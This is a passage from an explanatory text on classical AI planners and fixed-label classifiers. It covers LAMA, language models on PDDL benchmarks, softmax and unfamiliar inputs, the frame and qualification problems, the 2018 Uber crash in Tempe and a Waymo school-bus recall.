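| *True cost* | *8* | *24* |

The additive estimate counts a separate trip to C for every parcel. The maximum estimate is based on only one parcel, so it never overestimates but is not very informative. Even the best relaxed plan can be much shorter than any real plan. Helmert gives the example of a sliding-tile puzzle that takes 17 moves to solve, where the best relaxed plan has only 7.

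Many planners give up optimality for speed. Bonet and Geffner's planner HSP2 used weighted A*, which ranks states by g + W·h and so relies more on the heuristic h when W is large. If h is admissible, the resulting plan costs at most W times the optimum. HSP2 set W to 5 but used the additive heuristic, which is not admissible, so the bound did not apply.

### Fast Downward and LAMA

Fast Downward is a planner that won the main non-optimising track of the 2004 competition, and many later planners use its code. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes three programs that run one after another. The first translates the PDDL files into a more compact form. It finds groups of atoms of which only one can be true at a time, and replaces each group with a single variable. In the parcel task, the 11 changeable atoms become three variables, one for the robot's room and one for the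 state of each parcel. This rules out every impossible combination of atoms and leaves only the 48 reachable states.

The second program works out how each variable can change and which variables depend on others. For example, a parcel can leave B only if the robot is there, but the robot can move regardless of where the parcels are. Fast Downward's original heuristic used these dependencies to split a task into smaller ones. The third program searches for a plan.

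LAMA, which won the corresponding track in 2008, keeps this structure but changes the heuristics. It uses a version of the FF estimate and a count of landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. In our task, the robot must at some point be in C and at some point be carrying p2. LAMA favours states where it has achieved many landmarks. It keeps a separate queue of states for each estimate and takes states from the two queues in turn, so the search can still make progress if one estimate is misleading (Richter and Westphal, 2014, *The LAMA Planner*).

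LAMA has additional queues for states reached by actions that the heuristics mark as promising. Whenever it finds a state with a better estimate than any before, it takes the next 1,000 states from these queues. To save time, it computes a state's estimate only when it takes the state out of a queue, and uses the parent's estimate until then.

LAMA first searches greedily, always continuing from the state with the lowest estimate and ignoring the cost so far. Once it has a plan, it restarts with weighted A* to look for a lower-cost one, and lowers the weight each time it succeeds. A user who stops it early still gets the best plan found so far.

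### Tuning planners for competitions

The International Planning Competition has run every few years since 1998, and researchers build planners with its tasks and scoring rules in mind. Bonet and Geffner admitted that many design choices in their first planner, HSP, were ad hoc and partly aimed at doing well in the 1998 contest. HSP solved 82 of the 140 tasks in the first round, while its three rivals each solved 63 or 64, but it often took longer or produced longer plans.

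Richter and Westphal later tested which parts of LAMA had helped it win. The landmarks and the repeated searches both helped. But the FF estimate worked significantly worse when they adapted it to account for action costs, and in some domains a search that ignored costs solved far more tasks. For the promising queues, any value from 100 to 50,000 worked about as well as 1,000.

In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) got 29 planners from 1998 to 2023 running on modern computers and gave them the same tasks from 42 domains, with 30 minutes and 4 GiB of memory for each task. FF, from 2000, solved 537 tasks. The 2011 version of LAMA solved 781, and Levitron, from 2023, solved 953, the most of any planner. The gains came from the planners, since the computers were the same.

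Progress was less even in individual domains. System R, a planner from 2000, solved all 30 tasks in a domain that first appeared in 2008, while almost no other planner solved more than 20. Several of the best recent entries are portfolios, which run several planners or settings in turn, hoping that one suits the task.

The scoring rules also affect how planners are designed. Since 2011, most entries have aimed for either speed or plan quality. Lequen and colleagues report that DecStar, which won the 2023 track for speed, omits landmarks to save time and so solves fewer tasks in some domains. They excluded one family of planners because its 2008 entry had relied on knowledge of specific domains, which they confirmed by reading its source code. That entry broke the rules, but any planner tuned on known domains may do worse on a new one.

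### Can language models solve the same tasks?

Early large language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks. But in the abstract of a 2026 talk at ICAPS, the main academic conference on planning, Jendrik Seipp of Linköping University reported that the latest models beat even the strongest classical planners on several domains (*3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs*).

Seipp and two colleagues created 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 competition, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The domains included stacking blocks, running an elevator and pushing boxes around a warehouse, and the largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. For each task, a model got the two PDDL files and solved examples from two other domains, and had one attempt. The program VAL then checked every plan step by step.

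| Solver | Tasks solved out of 360 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition planner | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with all names scrambled | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| LAMA | 204 |

GPT-3.5, released in 2022, solved none. The scrambled test replaced every meaningful name, so the model could not use what it had learned about elevators or boxes. Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks on that test, which suggests that it mostly worked from the rules in the files. Any valid plan counted, however long, and the tasks did not involve durations or numbers, so the results do not cover optimal, temporal or numeric planning.

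Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) examined plan length in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks that required digging certain goal blocks out of their towers and stacking them. The model found optimal plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks, whereas LAMA began to have difficulty at about 25. A* with an admissible heuristic solved none of the tasks within its 60-second limit.

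Most of these tasks were easier than they sound because each goal block stood in a different tower. The best plan was always to uncover every goal block and then stack them in order, so the researchers could calculate its length with a simple formula. Gemini found valid plans for about 58% of the tasks in this version and optimal plans for 21%. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, it still found valid plans for about 58%, but optimal plans for only 10%. Even in the easier version, then, most of the valid plans were longer than necessary, which seems to contradict the paper's statement that the model stays at the optimum whenever it succeeds.

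*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports much less favourable results for four models in various agent set-ups, on tasks that needed only 2 to 30 actions. The agents failed to reach the goal in most cases, usually because they chose actions whose preconditions did not hold. They rarely recognised impossible tasks, although the instructions warned that there might be some. The most expensive set-ups cost up to 20 to 30 times more without raising average success. Performance depended mainly on the underlying model, so these failures are compatible with Gemini's good results, but they do show that building an agent around a language model is not enough to make it a reliable planner.

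Seipp himself thinks that using a language model as the planner is still rarely the best choice. He considers it faster, cheaper and far less energy-intensive to have the model write parts of a planner. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift towards models that write a solver for a whole family of tasks. People can then verify the solver once and run it many times without the model.

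*LeanPlan* (2026) applies the idea to optimal planning. GPT-5.6 Sol writes heuristics along with proofs that they are admissible, and a computer checks the proofs. A heuristic with a correct proof is admissible whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the language model. The resulting planner found optimal plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. On 270 new tasks, it solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. Both planners still failed on more than two-thirds of the tasks.

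### Soundness, completeness and optimality

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, meaning that each action's preconditions hold when it is executed and the final state satisfies the goal. Forward search is sound because it applies only actions whose preconditions hold in the current state. A language model is not guaranteed to return valid plans, but combining it with a validator that rejects every invalid plan makes the whole system sound.

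A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. HSP was not complete, because it moved from each state to one that looked best and could miss the goal altogether. Its successor, HSP2, keeps the other states in a queue and can return to them. If a search of this kind runs out of states, no plan exists. This guarantee assumes unlimited time and memory, so a planner that stops after 30 minutes without finding a plan has not shown that none exists. A validator that rejects bad plans can't make a language model complete, because the model may never produce a good one.

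A planner is optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost than the one it returns. A* is optimal when its heuristic is admissible. LAMA is not optimal, although its plans often improve the longer it runs.

All of these guarantees apply only to the task as described. If the designer forgets to list the door between B and C, a complete planner will prove that no plan exists. If the initial state mistakenly puts the robot in both A and C, an optimal planner will return the impossible five-step plan from the previous section, and VAL will accept that plan because it checks plans against the same two files.

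## How is a classifier with fixed labels built?

The designer of a planner writes out the rules of the task. This is usually impossible for a classifier, because nobody can define a stonefly in terms of pixels. Instead, the designers choose a fixed list of labels, collect examples of each, and run a training program that adjusts the classifier until its answers match the examples' labels.

### Choosing labels and collecting examples

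Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues described BugID, an early version of Dietterich's stream-insect project, in *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples* (2010). It identified nine taxa of stonefly larvae common in the Pacific Northwest; the project later reached 54 taxa. Two taxonomists independently identified every specimen. A pump then carried each insect along a tube of alcohol to a microscope, where a jet turned it until its back faced the camera, and an operator took four or five pictures. The team kept small and damaged specimens because real samples contain them. They found about 100 specimens of most taxa, but only 45 of one and 24 of another.

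Choosing the labels also takes care. *AquaMonitor* (Impiö, Rehsen and colleagues, 2025) presents pictures of 43,189 invertebrates from Finnish lakes, which experts had identified as precisely as they could. Some caddisflies are labelled by species, and others only by genus or family. To keep the labels from overlapping, the family label covers only specimens that the experts could not identify further. Two caddisflies of the same species can therefore have different labels if one was harder to identify. All nematode worms share one label, and some taxa have separate labels for young and adult forms. The 152 labels depend on what experts can tell apart under a microscope as well as on what lives in the lakes.

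### From scores to probabilities

Most image classifiers today are neural networks. The network first turns an image into a list of numbers called features, z₁, z₂ and so on, which measure how strongly various patterns are present. It then computes a raw score, or logit, for each label k as a weighted sum of the features:

ℓₖ = w₁ₖz₁ + w₂ₖz₂ + …

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If there are K labels, the probability of label k is

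pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + … + exp(ℓ_K))

Suppose a classifier has only three labels and gives a picture the logits 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Label | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Loss if this label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonefly | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Mayfly | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 1.82 |
| Caddisfly | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 2.22 |

Adding 10 to every logit, or subtracting 10 from every logit, changes none of the probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor (e¹⁰ or e⁻¹⁰), which cancels out. Suppose someone photographs a leaf, and it matches all three insects so badly that the logits are −8.0, −9.5 and −9.9. The classifier still gives "stonefly" a probability of 0.73. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so the 0.73 means only that stonefly fits much better than mayfly or caddisfly, which can be true even when all three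 fit badly.

The probabilities must also sum to one, so the three insects share all the probability and none is left for "none of these". With 54 labels, the highest probability is always at least 1/54, or about 2%, and a program that reports the most probable label always reports an insect. The designers could add a 55th label for everything else, but they would need examples of everything else.

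BugID had the same restriction without using softmax. It used hundreds of decision trees, which took small regions of the picture as input and voted for a taxon, and a second program combined the votes. Every vote was for one of the nine stonefly taxa, so no other answer was possible. The designers had to add a separate program to reject pictures of anything else before they reached the classifier.

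### Training with cross-entropy

Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct label. If the correct label of an example is y, the cross-entropy loss for that example is

L = −ln p_y

The training program minimises the average loss over all the training examples. In the table above, the loss is 0.32 if the insect is a stonefly and 2.22 if it is a caddisfly. A classifier that gave 54 labels equal probability would have a loss of ln 54, or about 4.0, on every picture.

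To reduce the loss, the program calculates its slope with respect to each logit, which is p − 1 for the correct label and p for every other label. If the insect is a stonefly, the slopes are −0.27, 0.16 and 0.11, so the program should raise the first logit and lower the other two. It can't set the logits directly, so it works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight affects them, then changes all the weights slightly. If one step raised the stonefly logit by 0.27 and lowered the others by 0.16 and 0.11, the probability of "stonefly" would rise from 0.73 to 0.80.

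The loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, even when the classifier already gives the right answer. With 54 labels, if the other logits are all equal, the correct one must be about 8.6 higher to reach a probability of 0.99. Training therefore pushes the network towards very confident choices between known labels. The loss has no term for an input that fits none of the labels, because the training set contains no such inputs.

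### Testing on held-out data

A large network can overfit, or partly memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them may be much higher than on new ones. Impiö and colleagues gave one of their networks only 20 passes through the data, while the others had 100, because it overfitted so severely. Designers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure accuracy on those. They often set aside another group, the validation set, for decisions such as which network to use.

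BugID's designers divided their specimens into three groups. They trained the classifier on two groups and tested it on the third, then repeated this until each group had been tested once. They kept all the pictures of each insect in the same group, because otherwise the classifier might have done well just by recognising an insect it had already seen.

BugID labelled 94.5% of the test pictures correctly. The researchers also showed 26 students and faculty members 50 labelled pictures of two very similar stoneflies and asked them to identify the stoneflies in 50 new pictures. The participants got 78.6% right on average, while BugID was right more than 90% of the time on both stoneflies, even though it had to choose among nine taxa. This doesn't show that BugID was better than a taxonomist with a microscope, because some of the participants were computer scientists and mechanical engineers,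 and the pictures hid many of the features that experts normally use.

Accuracy fell as the list of taxa grew. In 2011, the group's best methods classified about 88% of pictures correctly with 29 taxa and 74% with 54. Dietterich's later figure of about 90% for 54 taxa may reflect improved methods or be a rough figure for the whole project.

Held-out accuracy predicts future accuracy only if future inputs come from the same source as the test data. Formally, the usual assumption is that every pair of an input and its correct label, past or future, is an independent draw from one probability distribution. If the classifier gets 90% of 1,000 independent test specimens right, its true accuracy on that distribution is probably within about two percentage points of 90%. The calculation gives no such margin for any other distribution. Similarly, a planner's guarantees apply only to the task in its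 files.

The assumption can fail as soon as the designers collect the data. According to Dietterich, entomologists collected 100 specimens from each taxon, but taxa are not equally common in nature. In the Finnish data for 2021 and 2022, some taxa have thousands of specimens and many have fewer than five. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on a balanced test set can do better or worse in a stream, depending on which taxa are common there.

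Impiö and colleagues first tested similar networks on combined data from 2021 and 2022, keeping only the 42 labels with at least 50 specimens and splitting the data in the usual way. The best networks were 98.8% accurate. They then trained networks on all the 2021 specimens and tested them on specimens from 2022. The best accuracy was 88.2%, even though they counted only labels that had appeared in 2021. The second test also had more labels, many rare taxa and some different lakes, so the change of year can't explain the whole drop. But 88.2% is the better guide to the accuracy a monitoring programme would get the next autumn.

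Researchers who compete on the same test set see their scores, change their models and try again, so the test set gradually influences the design. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, presents splitting the data as the "one simple trick" behind machine learning, and discusses the criticism that researchers may eventually overfit to the test set too.

### Inputs that belong to no label

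Suppose 30% of the items in a net belong to none of the 54 taxa. The classifier gets all of these wrong. If it is 90% accurate on the other 70%, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%. Even a perfect classifier for the 54 taxa would reach only 70%. The held-out test does not measure these errors, because the test set contains only the 54 taxa.

The label list covers a small part of the species that exist. Dietterich's figure of 76,000 freshwater insect species worldwide may be too low, since the counts for individual insect orders in *Diversity and Ecosystem Services of Trichoptera* add up to more than 97,000. But the classifier's accuracy depends on the share of specimens that belong to unlisted species, which can be much smaller than the share of species that are unlisted. Of the 109 labels in the Finnish data for 2022, 24 had not appeared in 2021, but they accounted for only 72 of the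 18,279 test specimens, or 0.4%.

The Finnish share is low partly because the training data included nearly everything the monitoring programme had found the year before, and partly because experts had already sorted the samples, so they contained no leaves or trash. A share of 0.4% would hardly change an estimate of water quality, but a biologist looking for the first arrival of an invasive species needs those few specimens.

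Wrong labels also tend to be concentrated in a few classes. Lytle and colleagues tested BugID on ten kinds of animal that were not on its list. The rejection program let through 23% of the test results for these animals, and more than two-thirds of those were labeled as one of three of the nine stoneflies. Such errors distort the counts, so they could make a stream look healthier or more polluted than it is.

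In the same test, the equal error rate was between 20% and 23%, close to the 20% that Dietterich gives for the 54 taxa. If a net holds 1,000 items and 300 are unfamiliar, then at a 20% rate the rejection program accepts 60 of the unfamiliar items and rejects 140 of the familiar ones. An expert would have to identify 380 items by hand, and the other 620 would still include 60 that belong to no label. Lytle and colleagues thought a reasonable compromise was possible, since users could adjust how strict the rejection was and send the rejected specimens to a specialist. Dietterich later judged the 54-taxon classifier more harshly. Such a system could probably have saved a specialist some work, but a survey team could not have used it in place of a specialist.

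### Which features does training produce?

Dietterich attributes the difficulty to the fact that supervised deep learning, or training a neural network on labelled examples, learns only the features needed to separate the known classes. Training changes a feature only when the change lowers the loss, and the loss depends only on how well the network separates the labels. For example, all insects have six legs, so counting legs does not help distinguish 54 taxa of insects, and training does not push the network to count them. But a leg count would have been a good way to reject *Hyalella*, a small crustacean among the ten animals not on BugID's list.

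BugID's designers ran into this difficulty and had to build a separate model for rejection. The classifier needed parts of the picture that differ between taxa, but the rejection program had to recognise whether something was a stonefly at all, which required parts that the nine taxa have in common.

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, tested how the choice of labels affects the features a network learns. They trained one network on ten categories from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and another on the same ten plus 80 more. In the first network, every feature was strongly active on at least 20% of the test pictures. The second had many more specialised features, including five that were active on at most 2%. It was also better at noticing pictures from the ten categories that neither network had seen. It scored a random picture from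 those ten categories as stranger than a random familiar one 88.6% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the first network.

The "only" in Dietterich's explanation is a little too strong, however, because features that separate one set of labels often help with others. Impiö and colleagues used features from networks they had trained on the 42 common taxa to compare specimens from 47 rarer taxa, giving each specimen the label of the examples it most resembled. These labels were right 83% of the time, compared with 76% for the best general-purpose features. The networks had been trained on other images before the insects, so training on the 42 taxa doesn't account for all of that accuracy. Still, features that distinguish some insects seem to distinguish many of their relatives. They are less likely to help with a leaf, which differs from an insect in other ways than insects differ from each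 other.

### Starting from a pretrained model

In 2025 and 2026, designers often start from a network already trained on a very large and varied collection of images and adapt it to their own labels. The method that takes the least computation, linear probing, leaves this network unchanged and trains only a new final layer that computes the logits. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that the pretrained model DINOv2, with a single new layer, reaches 86.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photographs. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for a newer model.

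Linear probing can't create features that the pretrained network lacks. The 2025 review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* notes that specialised tasks such as detecting rare diseases often require fine-tuning, in which training also changes some or all of the original network. *CanViT* (2026) combines the two methods, starting with a final layer already fitted to the frozen network and then training the layer and the whole network together.

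Starting from a pretrained model also reduces the number of labelled examples needed. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) compared models that identify types of infrastructure in satellite images. With only 30% of the training data, every model got worse, but the pretrained ones kept more of their accuracy than a model trained only on the labelled data, and fine-tuned models kept the most. This could make a big difference to a project like BugID, which had only 24 specimens of one stonefly.

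Pretraining changes a network's features but not its list of labels. A network pretrained on millions of photographs may represent leaves very well, but if its new final layer has 54 outputs, one for each insect, softmax still divides all the probability for a photograph of a leaf among those 54 insects.

Models such as CLIP, which learned from images and text together, make the list much easier to change. A user types in the possible labels, and the model picks the one whose representation is closest to the image's. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* reports that one version of CLIP correctly classifies 68.4% of ImageNet pictures without any labelled training examples for the task. A biologist could add "leaf" by typing it. But the model still has to choose from the list, so if nobody adds "bottle cap", it will label a bottle cap in the net as a leaf or an insect.

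## What happens when the description leaves something out?

Anyone who describes an action for a planner has to decide what to write about the things the action does not change (the frame problem), the conditions it depends on (the qualification problem), and its indirect effects (the ramification problem). AI researchers first encountered these problems as puzzles in logic, but leaving out such details can also leave a robot stuck at a door, and a similar omission contributed to a pedestrian's death in 2018.

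### The frame, qualification and ramification problems

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, after trying to prove in logic that one person could telephone another. Their proof needed the extra assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With n actions and m facts that can change, they might have had to write m × n such statements. The parcel task has three actions and four predicates, which make 12 pairs. The action changes the predicate in five of these pairs, so the designer would need seven statements for the rest, such as "moving does not affect where parcels are". The designer would also need statements to cover the other parcels when the robot picks one up.

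STRIPS and PDDL avoid this work by copying every fact that an action does not mention into the next state. Logicians took longer to find a rule that does the same job. McCarthy proposed that a program should assume as few changes as possible, but Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a counterexample in which someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a person. We expect the person to die, but McCarthy's rule also allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait, because that story contains no more changes than the one we expect. Reiter later avoided this problem with a rule that a fact is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was true before and the action does not make it false. PDDL's formula for the next state gives the same result.

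The assumption can still be false, however it is written down. If a colleague carries p2 from C to B while the robot is on its way, the planner's state will still list p2 in C, and the robot will go to C to fetch it.

McCarthy illustrated the qualification problem in 1980 with a rowboat. Crossing a river in one requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can add more conditions. A program that had to confirm them all would never start crossing. McCarthy also used the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which both groups must cross a river in a small boat. He imagined someone suggesting that they walk to a bridge upstream. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out, so to solve it as intended, the solver has to assume that there is no bridge and that the boat does not leak.

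McCarthy wanted programs to make such assumptions by default and withdraw them when they learn otherwise. A program can do this only if its language can express what it learns. In the parcel task, `move` has two preconditions, and the planner treats them as the complete list. A real robot also needs a charged battery, a dry floor and an open door.

The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. In the PDDL manual's example, moving the briefcase also moves the dictionary inside it. A designer can add a general rule that an object is wherever its container is, instead of mentioning the contents in every action that moves a container. But the designer has to think of the consequence first. If the robot drops a parcel against a door that opens inwards, nobody can open the door, and few designers would think to include that effect in `drop`.

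### A locked door

Suppose somebody has locked the door between A and B. The parcel files have the predicate `connected` but nothing about locks, so the planner returns its usual eight-step plan, which starts with `move A B`. The robot drives up to the door and gets no further. If it carried out the remaining commands anyway, it would next try to pick up p1, which is in the other room.

A better robot would use execution monitoring, which means checking after each action whether the world matches what the plan predicted. The plan predicted `(robot-at B)`, but the robot's sensors indicate that it is still in A, so it requests a new plan from its present state. That state consists of the same seven atoms as the initial state, so the planner has the same problem as before and returns the same plan. A different planner would do no better, because the description allows only `move A B` in this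 state. Every plan has to start with that action, so the robot will keep driving up to the door until somebody unlocks it.

A programmer might try to break the loop by deleting `(connected A B)` after a failed move. The robot then has no way out of A, and there is nothing in A for it to pick up. The number of reachable states drops from 48 to one, and a complete planner correctly reports that no plan exists. It would do so even if the robot were holding the key. The description also no longer distinguishes a locked door from a wall, so if a caretaker unlocks the door an hour later, the robot still won't try it.

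To use the key, the robot needs a new action:

```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?r1 ?r2 - room)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?r1) (connected ?r1 ?r2)
                     (has-key))
  :effect (and (unlocked ?r1 ?r2) (unlocked ?r2 ?r1)))
```

The designer must also declare the predicates `has-key` and `unlocked`, make `(unlocked ?from ?to)` a precondition of `move`, and list the door between B and C as unlocked in both directions. The planner then finds a nine-step plan that starts by unlocking the door. These changes are small, and a person standing in the corridor would see at once that they were necessary. The planner can't discover them, because it searches only through combinations of the actions it already has. If the door later jams in damp weather, the robot will get stuck in the same loop.

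### How Shakey recovered from failures

The builders of Shakey knew that plans would go wrong, because wheels slip and sensors give false readings. They thought making a whole new plan after every action would take too much computation, so they wrote a program called PLANEX to supervise the robot. As Fikes and colleagues explain, PLANEX stored each plan in a table it used to work out which facts each remaining part needed. After every action, it worked backwards from the end of the plan to find the latest point from which the plan could continue. If the goal was already true, it stopped. If no part of the plan could run, it called STRIPS to make a new one.

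Suppose the robot in the parcel task fails to grip p2 in step 4. Continuing from step 5 requires the robot to be carrying both parcels, which it isn't. Resuming from step 4 requires the robot and p2 to be in C, and the robot to be carrying p1. Both conditions hold, so PLANEX would repeat step 4. By the same method, PLANEX could skip a step whose purpose had already been achieved, and it sometimes removed pointless detours that STRIPS had put in.

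PLANEX could also change which objects a plan used, because it replaced many of the particular doors, rooms and boxes with variables. In one experiment, Shakey had to go through a second room into a third and found a box blocking the door between them. PLANEX filled in the variables differently and sent the robot through a fourth room instead. Fikes and colleagues say PLANEX might deal with a locked door the same way.

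That works only where there is another way round, and in the parcel task the rooms lie in a row. In the operators Fikes and colleagues used for their planning experiments, a door was either open or closed, so a locked door would have counted as closed. The operator for opening a door required only that the robot be next to a closed one. With no other route, STRIPS would have planned to open the locked door again and again. (This could only have happened on paper, because the robot's routines for opening and closing doors were fictitious.)

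Fikes and colleagues considered an operator that is supposed to make some fact true but consistently fails to, and listed three remedies. The system could stop predicting the effect, restrict the operator to the conditions in which it works, or change the robot's physical routine so that it produces the predicted effect. They offered no algorithm for any of these, and noted that the problem comes up only with real robots, since a simulated one does whatever its model predicts. Our robot needs the second remedy, which the system could apply only if it had a term for the relevant condition.

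### Uncertainty that somebody has listed

Some planners do not assume that every action works. A contingent planner produces a plan with branches, such as "try the handle; if the door opens, go through; otherwise, use the key". A probabilistic planner also accounts for how likely each outcome is. Both can deal with our locked door if the designer anticipated it.

Suppose the designer estimates that the door is locked 5% of the time, and that even when it is unlocked, the robot's wheels slip and the move fails on 10% of attempts. After k failed attempts, the probability that the door is locked is

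0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ᵏ)

This comes to 34% after one failure, 84% after two and 98% after three, so the robot soon stops pushing and gets out the key, as it should.

Now suppose the door is unlocked, but someone has pushed a heavy cabinet against it. After the same three failures, the robot is again 98% sure that the door is locked, so it turns the key and tries again. In the model the door is now certainly unlocked, so wheel slip is the only remaining explanation for a failure. The robot therefore keeps trying even after ten more failures, although the model gives ten slips in a row a probability of one in ten billion. A probabilistic planner divides all its belief among the causes on its list, much as softmax divides all the probability among a classifier's labels.

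MYCIN had a similar limit. It attached measures of uncertainty to its diagnoses, but only to diagnoses it could represent. For McCarthy's cholera patient, it recommended only an antibiotic. This is a case of the qualification problem, since the treatment works only if the patient survives long enough to benefit. MYCIN carried out a rule's action when the rule's pattern matched a database, and because death was not in its ontology, no pattern could include that condition.

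When McCarthy asked experts whether doctors should be able to buy MYCIN for their own computers, some thought it would be fine if somebody kept the database up to date with new tests and antibiotics. Others thought it was fit only for experiments because it had no information about its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that this second view came partly from programmers' habit of regarding their users as idiots, since a doctor could read about the limitations in the documentation. An unattended robot has no user who can fill in what its model leaves out.

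A designer can add a catch-all category to the list, such as "something else is wrong", and have the robot call for help after five failures. This is often a good idea, but someone still has to decide what the system should do with the cases in that category. Uber's experimental cars had such a category.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo under computer control, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failures. The car was on a mapped test route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, and its speed, the weather and the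 darkness were all within Uber's limits for testing.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and the class affected its prediction of where the object would go. The software usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object classified as "other" no goal, treated it as standing still, and ignored it as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

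The software also used an object's previous positions to refine these predictions. But whenever it changed the object's class, as it did many times with the woman, it stopped using the positions from before the change.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
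| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Along the next lane, or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was walking steadily across the road. To detect this, the software needed to compare her positions over a second or two, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her class. It then usually treated her as a new, stationary object. When a class lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, like a typical member of that class. So for several seconds, every prediction placed her outside the car's path.

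According to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still use the person's speed to predict a path across the road, as long as it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, so it did not predict her path this way.

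In Dietterich's account, the jaywalker is the same kind of omission as the leaves in the insect net. The designers knew that people cross in the middle of the block, as anyone who has driven in a city does, but they had not put this into the software. The NTSB's findings refer to the "anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations, including this one.

A second set of rules then kept the car from braking hard. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which deceleration could build up to 5 m/s³. When avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After that second, if braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, the car was designed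 to sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay used up nearly all of that time. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it had predicted that a bicycle would ride along the next lane. By a rough calculation, the car was then still about 46 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within its own braking limits. A correct prediction at that point could have prevented the crash without exceptional braking.

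The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's software switched it off automatically, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system could not drive the car as Uber's could, but its braking did not depend on why a person was in the road.

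The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than any of this. She was in the driver's seat, looking at her phone. She spent 34% of the trip's driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, and its failure to guard against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

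The gap in the software's description was therefore not the only cause of the death. Uber expected its unfinished software to fail and relied on the operator to make up for it. But the gap is why the operator needed to step in, and she had completed that route 73 times, apparently without learning that she might have to do so at any moment.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its class changes. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and left Volvo's system switched on. According to the NTSB, when Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the fault, but rerunning the crash that prompted the changes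 does little to show how the software would handle another situation its design left out.

### Are recent driverless-car failures of the same kind?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had repeated trouble with school buses. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began an inquiry in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, the car did not remain stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing arm extended.

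Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release in August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. According to the report, the cars already had a category for school buses, and they were stopping or had stopped for the bus, as they should. But an existing feature also made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While waiting, a car sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

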